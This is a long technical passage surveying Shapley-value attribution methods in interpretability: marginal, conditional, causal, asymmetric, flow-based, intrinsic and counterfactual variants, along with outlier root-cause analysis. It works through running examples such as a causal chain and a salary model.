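Basu (2020), in *On Shapley Credit Allocation for Interpretability*, traces the disagreement to two similar questions, "Why did my model predict a person has cancer?" and "What caused my model to predict a person has cancer?" In one example, a gene affects whether people smoke, smoking causes lung cancer, and cancer causes chest pain. The model predicts cancer from smoking alone. Marginal values answer the "why" question by giving smoking all the credit. Causal values divide the credit between smoking and the gene, and give chest pain none.

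The same thing happens in trained models. Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026), in *FADO*, generated data from a chain of this kind and trained a tree-based model to predict the outcome from both causes. TreeSHAP gave the earlier cause low importance, although manipulating it would have had a large effect on the outcome.

In another of their test cases, a feature that was an effect of the outcome had high SHAP importance, although changing it would not have changed the outcome. A causal value function alone would not correct this as long as the target is the model's prediction, because the feature is a cause of that prediction, like home size in the model that predicted salaries.

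In the published reviews of Heskes and colleagues' paper, one reviewer asked why it makes sense to intervene on the features in a coalition, when other versions of SHAP only remove the remaining features to simulate how the model behaves without them. This reviewer thought the paper assumed the answer. Another reviewer thought that Janzing and colleagues had a different aim, to understand an algorithm rather than causal relations in the world. This second view also answers the first reviewer. Someone who wants to know how a change in a person's circumstances would affect the prediction has a reason to let other features respond to the coalition, while someone studying only the algorithm does not.

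### The dilemma over indirect influence

Kumar and colleagues describe a wider dispute over whether to credit features that a model does not use but that are related to ones it does. Some researchers would credit them, because a model can use information about a feature without taking that feature as an input. The standard example is redlining, in which lenders refused loans to whole neighbourhoods and so discriminated by race without recording anyone's race. Other researchers find it paradoxical to credit a feature whose value makes no difference to the output. Kumar and colleagues call the choice a catch-22 because both options have serious problems.

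Marginal values require predictions for combinations of inputs that may never occur. Suppose a data set contains X₁, X₂ and their product, X₃ = X₁X₂. To score the coalition of X₁ and X₂, the algorithm draws X₃ independently of them, so X₃ almost never equals X₁X₂. Such inputs never appear in the training data, so the explanation depends on how the model extrapolates. Kumar and colleagues cite work by Dylan Slack and others, who exploited this weakness. Slack's group built models that discriminated on realistic inputs but behaved differently on the artificial ones that KernelSHAP generates, so that the explanations made the models look fair.

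Conditional values avoid impossible combinations, but computing them exactly requires a separate conditional distribution for each of the 2ᵈ coalitions of d features. They also change when someone adds a redundant feature. Suppose the data for f = 3B gain a feature C that always equals B. A's conditional share falls from 3 to 2, and B's share of 6 becomes 3.5 each for B and C, even though the model makes the same predictions. Kumar and colleagues point out that two fairness audits of the same model could reach different figures in this way, depending on whether the auditor counts a stand-in for a sensitive feature as a separate player.

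Causal Shapley values only partly solve each problem. If C is a side effect of B and the model does not use it, C's share is zero, and A and B keep their shares of 3 and 6. But if the model uses C in place of B, all three are causes of the prediction, and the causal shares are also 2, 3.5 and 3.5. In the other example, setting X₁ and X₂ correctly makes X₃ equal to their product. But when only X₃ is set, X₁ and X₂ can still take values whose product is not X₃.

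Whether causal Shapley values credit a feature that acts through a proxy depends on the causal graph. If a lender's model uses an applicant's neighbourhood but not their race, race receives a causal share only if the graph contains a path from race to neighbourhood. An auditor who leaves out that path will find no influence from race. Conditional Shapley values would detect the association without a graph, but they would also credit features that merely correlate with the neighbourhood.

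### Choosing the question

In their 2026 taxonomy of additive attributions, Sarpong and Commey write that the value function is often the most consequential modelling choice in Shapley-based explanation, and they include it in their checklist of what every study should report. They associate marginal values with debugging and finding out how a model works, and conditional values with the predictive importance of features in the observed data. For tabular data, they recommend using marginal TreeSHAP values by default and also discussing conditional values when the correlations between features are structural and meaningful.

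*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes the same choice with two phrases common in the field, calling marginal values "true to the model" and conditional values "true to the data". The names of the methods are less reliable, so it is safer to check the formula. This paper lists work by Kjersti Aas and colleagues as an example of the "interventional" approach, while Kumar and colleagues, like Sarpong and Commey, class it as conditional. Urbaniak and colleagues use "plain SHAP" for the conditional kind and note that other authors use the same phrase for a version that draws each left-out feature independently of all the others.

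Sarpong and Commey's taxonomy has three standard value functions: marginal, conditional, and one that replaces left-out features with fixed reference values. It does not include causal values among them. Sarpong and Commey present causal values later, together with a causal graph, as the remedy for the common mistake of reading ordinary attributions as causal effects. One example is claiming that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the amount of its attribution. Causal Shapley values do not justify this claim either, because in the chain, raising A by one unit raises the expected prediction by 6, twice A's share.

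For the salary model, an auditor who wants to know how the program uses its inputs should look at the marginal values, which correctly show that it does not use age. Someone who wants to know how informative the employee's age is about her predicted pay should look at the conditional values, where age has 0.1148. The causal values, where age has 0.1406, show how her age, degree and post brought about the prediction.

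If the target is the employee's actual salary, the argument for marginal values no longer applies, because there is no program whose inputs an analyst could change without changing her.

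## How is credit shared between a first cause and the variables that pass its effect on?

In the chain A → B → Y, averaging over both orders of arrival gives A a share of 3 and B a share of 6. Using only the causal order, in which A arrives before B, gives A a share of 6 and B a share of 3. Both divisions use the same four coalition scores and add up to 9.

The causal order and the average differ only in how they divide the 6 units of A's effect on Y that pass through B. The causal order credits all 6 to A, because B has not yet been fixed when A is set, while the average splits them equally between A and B.

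Suppose the order A, B has weight w and the order B, A has weight 1 − w. Then

- A's share = 6w
- B's share = 9 − 6w

The causal model determines the coalition scores but not w, so two people who agree on the whole model can still disagree about the shares.

### Asymmetric Shapley values

Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, proposed using causal knowledge to choose the weights. Their share for a variable is still an average of what it adds on arrival, but the orders no longer count equally:

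φᵢ = Σ w(π) · [ v(i and all variables before it in π) − v(all variables before i in π) ]

The sum runs over all orders π, and the weights w(π) are non-negative and sum to 1.

Frye and colleagues' argument against equal weights concerns redundant variables. If B were always exactly 2A, the two would carry the same information about Y, and symmetry would require them to share the credit equally. Frye and colleagues think one might instead want to give all the credit to A, since A determines B.

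Frye and colleagues write that asymmetric values are the only ones with efficiency, linearity and the null-player property, but that is true only if negative weights are also ruled out. With w = 2 in the chain, A would receive 12 and B −3, and all three properties would still hold.

Frye and colleagues describe two ways to use causal knowledge. The "distal" approach gives equal weight to every order in which known causes precede their effects, and no weight to the rest. The "proximate" approach uses only orders in which effects precede their known causes, so in the chain A gets 0 and B gets 9. Neither approach needs a full causal graph. In a model that predicts income from census data, Frye and colleagues specified only that age, sex, race and native country causally precede the other features. Averaged over the data, sex had a relatively small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric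 one, because it helps to predict later features such as occupation and working hours.

A variant of the proximate approach can be used to test for discrimination. Frye and colleagues simulated college admissions in which most women applied to the more competitive department. In one data set, gender affected admission only through the choice of department. In the other, men also received more referrals, which the data did not record. They trained a neural network on each data set and computed shares with department always placed before gender. Gender's share was close to zero for the first network and clearly different from zero for the second. Placing department first reflects a judgement that gender's influence through the choice of department is fair, so gender is credited only with what it adds beyond that.

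Frye and colleagues also score coalitions by conditioning on observed values, as conditional Shapley values do. Heskes and colleagues point out that this choice is independent of the choice of orders, so asymmetric values can use interventions instead. The result is often the same. When causes always come before their effects in the order, every coalition contains all the causes of its members. If there are no hidden confounders, observing the members' values gives the same distribution for the remaining variables as setting them.

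In the salary example, the only causal order is age, then education, then seniority. Under either value function, the asymmetric shares are 0.3 for age, 0.1625 for education and 0.045 for seniority, compared with causal Shapley values of 0.1406, 0.2563 and 0.1106.

The two value functions give different results if A and B are linked only by a hidden common cause. Asymmetric values are then the same as symmetric ones, because there is no causal order to impose. In both cases, A receives 3 under conditioning and 0 under intervention.

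The package described in *shapr* (2025) computes both asymmetric and causal Shapley values in R and Python. The user supplies a partial causal order and, for causal values, says which groups of features have hidden confounders. Companeetz, Cifuentes and Abriola (2026) show in *Beyond Shapley* that restricting the orders can also greatly reduce the computation needed for exact values.

### An arrow with no effect

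Heskes and colleagues object that asymmetric values can change abruptly when someone adds an arrow that does nothing. Their example is the XOR function, which is 1 if exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. Suppose the inputs are independent and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the mean output is 1/2. In a case where the output is 1, setting one input leaves the expected output at 1/2, and setting the other then raises it to 1. The input set second therefore adds 1/2, and averaging over both orders gives each input a share of 1/4.

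Adding an arrow of zero strength from X₁ to X₂ doesn't change the coalition scores, but it means X₁ must be added before X₂. The asymmetric Shapley values therefore change to (0, 1/2), while the causal Shapley values stay at (1/4, 1/4).

The jump also appears when a real link gradually weakens. In a case where both inputs and the output are 0, the causal values approach (−1/4, −1/4) as the link weakens, which are also the values without an arrow. The asymmetric values approach (0, −1/2) and change to (−1/4, −1/4) only when the analyst deletes the arrow. Heskes and colleagues found the same jump in neural networks trained on simulated data.

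The chain in the running example has no such jump, because the 6 units in dispute shrink to zero as B's dependence on A does. The jump arises when two variables interact, so that the effect of one depends on the value of the other. This matters in practice because data can't reliably distinguish a very weak arrow from a missing one.

One argument for asymmetric values is that the order of events is often known even when their effects on each other are not. If X₁ always happens before X₂, an analyst can put X₁ first whether or not the causal graph has an arrow between them, so the shares don't jump when the arrow is added or removed. The shares then describe how the expected output changed as the events happened. Heskes and colleagues accept that asymmetric values may be preferable when there is a clear order in time, but consider symmetric values much less sensitive to errors in the causal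 model.

Heskes and colleagues also report psychological arguments on both sides. One theory, which they trace to the philosopher David Lewis, holds that people judge causes by considering possible scenarios, which resembles averaging over orders. Work by the psychologist Barbara Spellman suggests that when events form a chain in time, people give most of the credit or blame to the first cause, which favours the causal order. Heskes and colleagues leave it to future user studies to show whether their explanations suit the people who use them. Such studies could show which division people find natural, but that division may still be the wrong one for a particular purpose.

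### Crediting arrows instead of variables

In *Shapley Flow*, Wang, Wiens and Lundberg (2020) object to both divisions. Suppose someone starts recording a variable C that lies between B and Y and always equals B. As with the redundant feature in the previous section, A's causal Shapley value falls from 3 to 2, although nothing in the system has changed. With causes first, A keeps its share of 6 and B gets 3, but C gets 0 even though changing C would change Y.

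Their alternative, Shapley Flow, gives credit to the arrows of the graph. It compares a case with a background in which every source (a variable with no incoming arrows) has a reference value. Every other variable must be fully determined by its causes, so in the running example B's noise term must become a separate source, N. The reference values of A and N can be their means, both 0, and the target is 3B, which leaves out Y's own noise.

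1. At the start, A, N and B are all 0, and so is the target.
2. A's observed value of 1 travels along the arrow A → B. B becomes 2 and the target rises to 6. Both arrows on this path, A → B and B → Y, receive 6.
3. N's value of 1 travels along N → B. B becomes 3 and the target rises to 9. The arrows N → B and B → Y each receive 3.

The arrow A → B ends up with 6, N → B with 3, and B → Y with 9. Starting with N would give the same numbers because the chain is linear. In a non-linear model the order matters, so Shapley Flow averages over the orders that a depth-first search can produce. Such a search follows each path to the target before returning to the last fork.

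When a variable passes an effect on, as much credit flows out of it as flows in, so 9 units flow into B and 9 flow out. Including C would add one more arrow that carries 9 units and leave the other arrows unchanged. Wang and colleagues call this property boundary consistency and prove that Shapley Flow is the only method that combines it with versions of efficiency, linearity and the null-player property defined for arrows.

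In Shapley Flow, the credit of successive variables overlaps. If each variable's credit is the sum over its outgoing arrows, A has 6 and B has 9, which add up to 15 because the 6 units from A count at both. Shapley Flow avoids dividing these units between A and B, but it doesn't produce a single list of shares that sum to the total. It also requires a complete causal graph, while asymmetric values need only a partial order.

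*Flow-based Attribution in Graphical Models* (Singal, Michailidis and Ng, 2021) develops a similar method, the recursive Shapley value. It starts from a change in the sources and works down the graph. If A changes from 0 to 1 and the noise terms vary as usual, the expected outcome rises by 6, and the method assigns this 6 to A. A would have received nothing if the arrow A → B had not passed on the change, so the arrow carries the full 6. B receives this flow and passes it on to Y.

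This calculation does not use B's observed value of 3. The method therefore explains only 6 of the 9 units, unless the analyst also treats B's noise term as a source.

If A also affected Y directly, with Y = 3B + 4A + noise, the same change in A would raise the expected outcome by 10, with 6 flowing through the arrow A → B and 4 through the arrow A → Y. In linear models, the flow along a path is the change in the source multiplied by each coefficient on the path, as in the geneticist Sewall Wright's path analysis, introduced a century ago.

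The recursive method's advantage over older methods appears in non-linear models. *Axiomatic effect propagation in structural causal models* (Singal and Michailidis, 2024) gives an example in which B always equals A, and Y = A × B. Changing A from 0 to 1 raises Y from 0 to 1. The natural direct effect, a standard measure that changes A only along its direct arrow to Y, is 1 × 0 = 0. The natural indirect effect, which changes only B, is 0 × 1 = 0, so together they account for none of the change. The recursive method treats A's two outgoing arrows as players. Each adds 1 if it is activated second and nothing if it is activated first. Averaging over the orders, as before, gives each arrow 1/2, but this now divides credit between two routes rather than between a cause and the variable that passes its effect on.

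Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, object that flow methods assign no contribution to an intermediate variable itself. Adding the variable's noise term as a source, as Wang and colleagues did in their experiments, largely answers this objection. Sun and colleagues' method, DAG-SHAP, also treats arrows as players, but makes the variables' shares add up to the total. It allows only orders in which a variable's incoming arrows come before its outgoing ones, and gives each variable the sum of what its outgoing arrows add. In the chain, this leaves one order, in which A → B adds 6 and B → Y adds 3.

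DAG-SHAP's result differs from the asymmetric one when a first cause also has a direct arrow to the target. That arrow may come after those of later variables, so the first cause can gain credit from interacting with its own effects. Sun and colleagues consider this a requirement, and asymmetric values don't meet it. But DAG-SHAP still has the XOR problem. Adding an arrow of zero strength from X₁ to X₂ leaves three valid orders of the arrows, and in two of them X₂'s arrow to the output comes after X₁'s. The shares move from (1/4, 1/4) to (1/6, 1/3), a smaller jump than before.

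### Crediting only what a variable adds

Suppose a delay to train A holds up train B, which in turn holds up train C. We can ask how late C would have been if B had arrived on time, or how late C would have been if B had added no delay of its own to the delay from A. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2021) introduces a measure for the second question, called intrinsic causal contribution.

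They first rewrite the target in terms of noise terms alone. A has no causes in the model, so it counts as its own noise term. If N is the noise term of B and M is that of Y, substituting one equation into the other gives

Y = 3(2A + N) + M = 6A + 3N + M

The measure is then calculated from how much knowing the value of each term reduces the uncertainty about Y. Uncertainty can mean variance or entropy, so the measure describes typical variation, not one particular outcome (although noise terms can be players in explaining a single event). If A, N and M all have variance 1, the variance of Y is 36 + 9 + 1 = 46, where A contributes 36, B contributes 9, and Y's own noise contributes 1.

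In a non-linear model, a noise term's contribution can depend on which other noise terms are already known, so Janzing and colleagues use Shapley's formula to average that contribution over all the orders in which the terms could become known. The noise terms are independent and none causes another, so there is no reason to put some of them first.

Noise terms usually can't be manipulated and often can't be observed, so Janzing and colleagues define a structure-preserving intervention to give the measure a causal meaning. An ordinary intervention on B would cut it off from A. In a structure-preserving one, the experimenter observes A, draws a new noise value n′ at random from the usual distribution, and sets B to 2A + n′. B still depends on A as before, and the joint distribution of all the variables stays the same. Because n′ is random, any association between n′ and Y must be due to what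 B itself added.

They considered a version of causal Shapley values that uses ordinary interventions but divides variance instead of a deviation from the mean. In the running example, it gives A 18 and B 27. They rejected it for their purpose because B would receive credit even if it only passed on A's value. The intrinsic measure gives such a variable no credit, and adding one to the model doesn't change any other contribution.

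Leaving a first cause out of the model changes how credit is shared. Without A, 2A + N would count as B's noise term, and B's contribution would rise from 9 to 45. Janzing and colleagues accept this. Similarly, if nobody knows about the first author of a document, the second may get credit for the whole text.

The measure also depends on details of the equations that no experiment on the observed variables could determine. Let X and Y be binary, and let N be a fair coin toss. X has an intrinsic contribution of half a bit of entropy if Y is the XOR of X and N, but none if Y equals N. In both models, Y is a fair coin toss whatever value X is set to, so X's causal Shapley value is zero. Janzing and colleagues defend the difference using the example of an encrypted message, which looks random to anyone without the key but still depends on the original text.

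Jung and colleagues note that the intrinsic measure requires noise values that can be reconstructed from the data, that they know of no set of axioms that justifies it, and that it lacks causal symmetry. To see how it breaks this axiom, remove B's noise term, so that B = 2A exactly. With A at 1 and B at 2, setting either variable to its observed value has the same effect on Y, and causal symmetry requires equal shares. The methods then treat A and B as follows:

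| Method | A and B in the original chain | A and B if B = 2A exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Causal Shapley value | 3 and 6 | 3 and 3 |
| Asymmetric Shapley value, causes first | 6 and 3 | 6 and 0 |
| Shapley Flow, outgoing arrows | 6 and 9 | 6 and 6 |
| Intrinsic contribution, in units of variance | 36 and 9 | 36 and 0 |

Whether B should get no credit, as in the last column, depends on which other values B could have taken. A train that has to wait for a late connection adds no delay of its own, so it seems wrong to blame it for the delay it passes on. But an author who receives a faulty draft and sends it on unchanged could have corrected it. As Janzing and colleagues point out, one may then blame this author as well as the one who wrote the draft, and an ordinary intervention models that choice better because it lets B take a value that A did not determine.

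## Can the shares add up to the outcome actually observed?

In the chain A → B → Y, the causal Shapley values of A and B sum to 9, but Y was 10. The missing unit is Y's noise term. A coalition's score is a mean over everything the coalition leaves open, and even the full coalition leaves the target's own noise open. The deviation from the mean therefore has two parts:

y − E[Y] = ( E[Y | do(x)] − E[Y] ) + ( y − E[Y | do(x)] )

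The shares divide only the first bracket. For the highly paid employee, they sum to 0.5075. The second bracket is 0.1, which none of her traits accounts for. A model's prediction has no such remainder, because the inputs determine the output.

The remainder can be larger than the part the shares divide. If Y's noise term had been −9 instead of 1, Y would have equaled its mean of 0, but A and B would still have received shares of 3 and 6. Anyone who took these shares as an explanation of the outcome would be explaining a deviation of 9 when the actual deviation was 0.

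### Adding the target's noise as a player

Parafita and colleagues prove that the remainder can become a share of its own under two assumptions. No hidden confounder may affect the target, and the target's noise must be additive, which means that Y = f(direct causes) + M, where M is the noise term. If M joins the other players, its share is

φ_M = y − E[Y | direct causes]

The other variables' shares don't change, and the total becomes y − E[Y]. In the running example, A's share is 3, B's is 6, and M's is 10 − 9 = 1.

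The coalition scores show why. The last column is for a different model, discussed below, in which the noise multiplies instead of adding.

| Coalition | Without M | With M, additive | With M, multiplicative |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A | 6 | 7 | 12 |
| B | 9 | 10 | 18 |
| A and B | 9 | 10 | 18 |

With additive noise, M adds the same amount to every coalition, namely its observed value minus its mean. M's share is the average of these contributions, so it is also that amount. This amount equals y − E[Y | direct causes], because f(direct causes) appears in both terms and cancels.

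A and B each add the same amount to a coalition whether or not it contains M, so including M leaves their shares unchanged, just as including the non-ancestor C did.

The proof requires an unconfounded target so that setting M does not change the distribution of the other causes, and so that the expected outcome under intervention equals the ordinary conditional mean E[Y | direct causes], which a regression can estimate. Suppose a hidden cause made the noise terms of B and Y always equal, and that A and this shared noise were normal with variance 1. Among cases with B = 3, the noise would average 0.6, so a regression would predict 9.6 and leave a residual of 0.4. The causal shares of A and B would still be 3 and 6, so the total would be 9.4 instead of 10.

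In practice, Parafita and colleagues train a model to predict Y from its direct causes, divide the model's prediction among the ancestors, and assign the residual to the noise, which takes no extra computation. The residual also contains any model error and the effect of any unrecorded cause, so a large noise share isn't evidence that the outcome was due to chance.

### When the noise is not additive

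Now suppose that Y = 3B × M, where M has mean 1 and took the value 2, so that y = 18. Without M, the coalition scores are the same as before. M adds nothing to the empty coalition, 6 to A, and 9 to any coalition that contains B. Shapley's formula gives 4 to A, 8.5 to B and 5.5 to M. These shares still sum to 18, because efficiency doesn't depend on additivity. But the separation fails, since M's share is 5.5 while the residual is 9, and A and B no longer keep their shares of 3 and 6.

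A yes-or-no outcome raises a further problem, because the value of the noise cannot be determined from the data. In the salary example, suppose the noise term of salary, like that of education, is a random number between 0 and 1. The employee is highly paid, so her number was below 0.9, but its exact value is unknown. If it was 0.05, she would have been highly paid whatever her traits, and the noise receives about 0.293 of the total deviation of 0.6075. If it was 0.85, she needed both the degree and the senior post to be highly paid. The noise then receives about −0.033, and her three traits together receive slightly more than the whole deviation.

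### Making noise terms the only players

If every noise term is a player, setting all of them determines the outcome, so the full coalition's score is the observed outcome. In the running example, Y = 6A + 3N + M, where N is B's noise term, and all three terms took the value 1. Each term adds the same amount whatever order they are set in, so A receives 6, N receives 3 and M receives 1.

The total is now 10 whatever form the equations take, provided the noise values are known. But the players have changed, and N's share covers only what B itself added, as in intrinsic causal contribution.

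*Causal structure based root cause analysis of outliers* (Janzing, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2019) applies this idea to single extreme events, because the most extreme variable need not be the root cause. Suppose Y = X + N, where X and N each have standard deviation 1. If X is 2 and N is 1, then Y is 3, about 2.1 of its own standard deviations from the mean. Y is a slightly stronger outlier than X, although X contributed more to Y than N did and N's value was not very unusual.

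They divide an outlier score rather than y − E[Y]. The score is the negative logarithm of the probability of an event at least as extreme as the observed one, so an event with a probability of 5% has a score of about 3. The calculation starts with all noise terms fixed at their observed values, which makes the event certain and its log probability zero. It then lets the terms vary as usual, one at a time. Once all of them vary, the log probability equals minus the outlier score. A noise term's contribution is the fall in log probability when that term is allowed to vary, averaged over all orders. Contributions can be negative, since an unusual value at one variable may have made the target less extreme.

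These shares can differ greatly from the shares of the deviation. If the three noise terms of the running example are normal with variance 1, the probability that Y reaches 10 or more is about 7%, which gives a score of 2.66. A receives 0.88 of this, N 0.97 and M 0.81. The shares are almost equal, and A no longer has the largest. When any two terms are fixed at 1, Y reaches 10 only if the third is at least 1, which has a probability of 16% whichever term it is. A's value was therefore no more surprising than the other two, even though A supplied most of the units.

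The log scale helps when comparing scores along a chain of causes. Janzing and colleagues show that when a cause has a score of at least c, the probability that its effect has a score of at least c + Δ is at most e^(−Δ). A mild outlier is therefore unlikely to produce a much stronger one.

### A successor based on gradients

Averaging over orders is slow in large systems, and fixing some noise terms while drawing others at random requires access to the training data. Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Score-based Integrated Gradient for Root Cause Explanations of Outliers*, replace the orders with gradients in a method they call SIREN. It works in four steps:

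1. Fit each variable as a function of its direct causes, and take the residuals as the noise values.
2. Train a neural network to estimate how the log density of each noise term changes with its value.
3. Simulate paths that lead from the outlier back towards normal data.
4. Along each path, use the chain rule to add up how much each noise term changes the target's negative log density, and average over the paths.

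The method also allows the spread of a variable's noise to depend on its causes, as when delays become less predictable on busy routes.

In the running example, a gradient calculation along a straight path from zero would divide the score in the ratio 6 : 3 : 1, because with normal noise the density depends only on y, and y responds to the three terms in that ratio. At least in this linear case, the gradient calculation therefore recovers the ranking that the Shapley method did not preserve.

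Nguyen and colleagues disturbed the noise of some variables and scored methods on how well they ranked those variables, with 100 for a perfect ranking. On random graphs of 50 to 100 variables, SIREN averaged 85.0 and the Shapley method 58.6. In a simulation of delays in an online shop's cloud services, where the relationships were linear, the two scored almost the same, at 92.1 and 92.2. These tests measure how well a method finds the disturbed variables, which it can do without giving accurate shares.

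The claim that SIREN's shares add up is weaker. The definition of a share multiplies the variable's accumulated gradient by half the distance between its observed and reference noise values. In their proof of efficiency, Nguyen and colleagues treat this factor as a constant and absorb it into the outlier score, but it differs between variables, so the shares as defined do not generally sum to the change in the score. The factor also has the variable's units, so recording one delay in seconds instead of minutes would multiply its share by 60.

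### Replaying the event with different causes

Another way to explain a single event is to ask the counterfactual question of what would have happened if some causes had been different but the noise had stayed the same. With additive noise, one can answer this by recovering the noise values from the residuals, changing the chosen variables, and recomputing everything downstream with the same noise.

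Sharma, Li and Jiao (2022), in *The Counterfactual-Shapley Value*, use this to explain why a system's output differs from its output at a reference time, such as the same day a week earlier. A coalition's score is the change in today's output when its members return to their reference values. One of their examples is a computer system that crashes when its load reaches 0.9, where

load = 0.5X₁ + 0.4X₂ + 0.9X₃

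All three inputs were 0 at the reference time and are 1 now. X₃ alone is enough to cause a crash, while X₁ and X₂ can cause one only together. The formula gives X₃ two thirds of the crash and X₁ and X₂ a sixth each, the same split as in the glove market.

For the chain, the reference can be a day on which every variable and noise term was 0. Returning A to 0 but keeping today's noise makes B equal to 1 and Y equal to 4, a change of 6. Returning B to 0 makes Y equal to 1, a change of 9, and so does returning both A and B. These are the same coalition scores as before, so A receives 3 and B receives 6. The shares again total 9, because Y's noise term of 1 is present before and after the change and cancels.

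Sharma and colleagues acknowledge this remainder and advise choosing a reference day with similar noise. They applied the method to an advertising system at Microsoft, where the output was the average number of ads that matched a search query. The shares summed to within 0.10% of the actual change on every day they examined. On 4 December 2021, greater demand from advertisers in the internet and telecoms category raised the output by 4.5%, while a change in the number of searches about hobbies and leisure lowered it by 1.7%. More searches can lower the average if they fall in a category with few ads.

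Sharma and colleagues also simulated such a system and disturbed two of its ten categories, one of which should have had the larger effect. Their counterfactual method identified that category almost every time when they disturbed advertisers' demand, and 70–80% of the time when they disturbed the number of searches. Causal Shapley values did no better than chance. But the two methods also used different models. The causal Shapley values came from a single model that predicted the overall average directly, whereas the counterfactual method modelled each category and then calculated the average with the known formula. They report that the single model predicted less accurately, which may explain much of the difference in results.

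### What counterfactuals add

In a linear chain, counterfactual and causal Shapley values agree. They differ when a cause affects only some individuals and the outcome is evidence about whether this individual is one of them.

*Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions* (Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim, 2025) gives the example of a flu shot that never causes flu. Without the shot 91% of people fall ill, with it 1% do, and a tenth of the population gets it, so the overall rate is 82%. Alice had the shot and fell ill anyway. The shot's causal Shapley value is 0.01 − 0.82 = −0.81, which is how far the shot lowered her expected risk. But anyone who falls ill despite the shot would also have fallen ill without it, so the shot made no difference in Alice's case and its counterfactual Shapley value is 0.

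Their value function compares the actual outcome with the outcome if the coalition's members had taken values drawn from their usual joint distribution. It averages over all noise values that fit what was observed. Shapley's formula then divides the total as before. Lee and colleagues require three properties of such an explanation:

- Causal admissibility: a variable gets zero if changing it could not have changed the outcome in any situation consistent with the observations, whatever the other variables were set to.
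- Causal explanatory power: a variable gets a non-zero share whenever some admissible method would give it one.
- Causal normality: if a cause raises the outcome by the same amount in two models but is more unusual in one of them, it gets a larger share there.

Causal Shapley values violate admissibility, as the flu shot example shows. This violation is consistent with the axiom of causal irrelevance, which concerns variables that do not affect the population distribution of outcomes.

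Counterfactual Shapley values have all three properties, but they have explanatory power only in a weak form that allows exceptions when effects cancel. Suppose A also lowered Y directly, so that Y = 3B − 3A + noise. Setting A to 1 would raise Y by 3 if B were free to respond and lower it by 3 if B were fixed. These effects cancel, so A's share would be zero under both causal and counterfactual values, even though A affects Y both directly and through B. Lee and colleagues suggest reporting the variance of a variable's contributions next to their mean, which would expose the cancellation. They do not show that theirs is the only method with the three properties, so the case for it is less complete than the case for causal Shapley values, which have a uniqueness theorem.

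Their tests used data from models they had built. In one, they trained one classifier on coloured images of digits and another on greyscale versions. The zeros were white, so hue could not affect either classifier's output for them. Causal Shapley values correctly assigned hue no share for the greyscale classifier, but assigned it a share for the colour classifier even when the digit was a zero. In that case, the range of possible counterfactual values included 0. In another test, two classifiers judged whether a person's mouth was open in a photograph, and one had been trained on data reweighted to remove the link between smiling and an open mouth. The sign of the share for smiling reliably distinguished the two classifiers only when counterfactual values were used.

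Lee and colleagues say these results match human intuition, but they relied on their own intuition, and no users took part. They also designed their definition to give a share of zero to a cause that made no difference in the case at hand. The experiments are better evidence that the two kinds of values differ in realistic models than that people would prefer one of them.

The main drawback is that counterfactual values depend on facts that may be impossible to learn from data. Suppose an investor either buys a stock or bets against it, each with probability ½, and makes money. In one model, the stock rises or falls at random, and the decision determines which movement is profitable. In another, the profit is a coin toss unrelated to the decision. Either decision makes money half the time in both models, so no experiment on the decision could tell them apart. With the decision as the only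 player, its causal Shapley value is 0 in both models, but its counterfactual share is ½ in the first and 0 in the second.

Lee and colleagues prove that for binary variables, observational data alone give no information about any counterfactual Shapley value. Given a causal graph, their algorithm can bound the values by searching for the smallest and largest ones among neural models that fit both the graph and the data. Sharma and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming additive noise, so that the residuals determine every counterfactual.

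Counterfactual values do not close the gap between 9 and 10, even with perfect knowledge. Parafita and colleagues suggest that explaining a particular outcome calls for some kind of counterfactual value function. These two functions hold the target's noise fixed instead of giving it a share, so they explain what the causes did under that noise. The shares sum to y − E[Y] only if the noise is also a player.

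### Explaining a change in the mean

Companies often want to know why a figure such as average daily revenue changed between two periods. *A Unified Approach to Interpretable Causal Root Cause Attribution* (Zhou, Janzing and colleagues, 2026) describes an established method in which the players are mechanisms. A variable's mechanism is its distribution given its direct causes. The score of a set T of mechanisms is the target's mean when the mechanisms in T take their new form and the rest keep their old one. Shapley's formula then divides the difference between the new and old means among the mechanisms.

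Suppose that in the second period the mean of A rises from 0 to 1, and B responds to A more strongly, so that B = 3A + noise. The mean of Y then rises from 0 to 9. Changing only A's mechanism would raise it to 6, and changing only B's would leave it at 0, because A would still average 0. A's mechanism therefore receives ½ × 6 + ½ × 9 = 7.5, and B's receives 1.5.

If the mechanisms are known, the shares sum exactly to the change in the mean, because no single outcome's noise is involved. Zhou and colleagues report that the shares typically do not sum exactly with fitted models, and that comparisons based on about 30 days of data per period are often unstable. They also object that Shapley's formula averages over impossible orders when the variables have only one causal order. Applying A's change first would give shares of 6 and 3. The objection seems weaker here than for the values of variables,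 because A can affect B even if A's mechanism did not change first. B's response to A could well have strengthened before A began to rise.

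## What must be known about the causal structure?

A coalition's score is the result of an experiment that usually nobody has run. To calculate the scores from data on what happened anyway, Parafita and colleagues make three assumptions:

- The causal graph is known and has no cycles. It shows which variables respond to an intervention. The absence of cycles means that the variables have a causal order, in which each depends only on earlier ones.
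- Every coalition's score is identifiable, meaning that the graph and the observational data together determine it. Hidden confounders can prevent this.
- Every combination of values has a positive probability. The calculation needs the mean outcome for many combinations, and data can't supply a mean for one that never occurs.

The analyst doesn't need to know the equations, only which variables appear in each.

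### From an intervention to an average

An estimand is a formula that expresses the result of an intervention in terms of the observational distribution. In the salary example, the intervention do(E = e) removes the factor P(e | a) from the product for the four variables. Summing over age and seniority in what remains gives

E[Y | do(E = e)] = Σₐ P(a) · Σₛ P(s | a, e) · E[Y | e, s]

The inner sum is the mean outcome among employees of age a with education e, so the formula shortens to

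E[Y | do(E = e)] = Σₐ P(a) · E[Y | e, a]

Among graduates, 85.5% of the older employees and 78% of the younger ones are highly paid. Weighting these figures by the shares of older and younger employees in the whole workforce gives 0.25 × 0.855 + 0.75 × 0.78 ≈ 0.799, which matches the earlier result for a degree granted by intervention.

Jung and colleagues give the general formula for any coalition S when there are no hidden confounders:

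E[Y | do(S = s)] = Σ E[Y | x] · Π P(xⱼ | pre(xⱼ))

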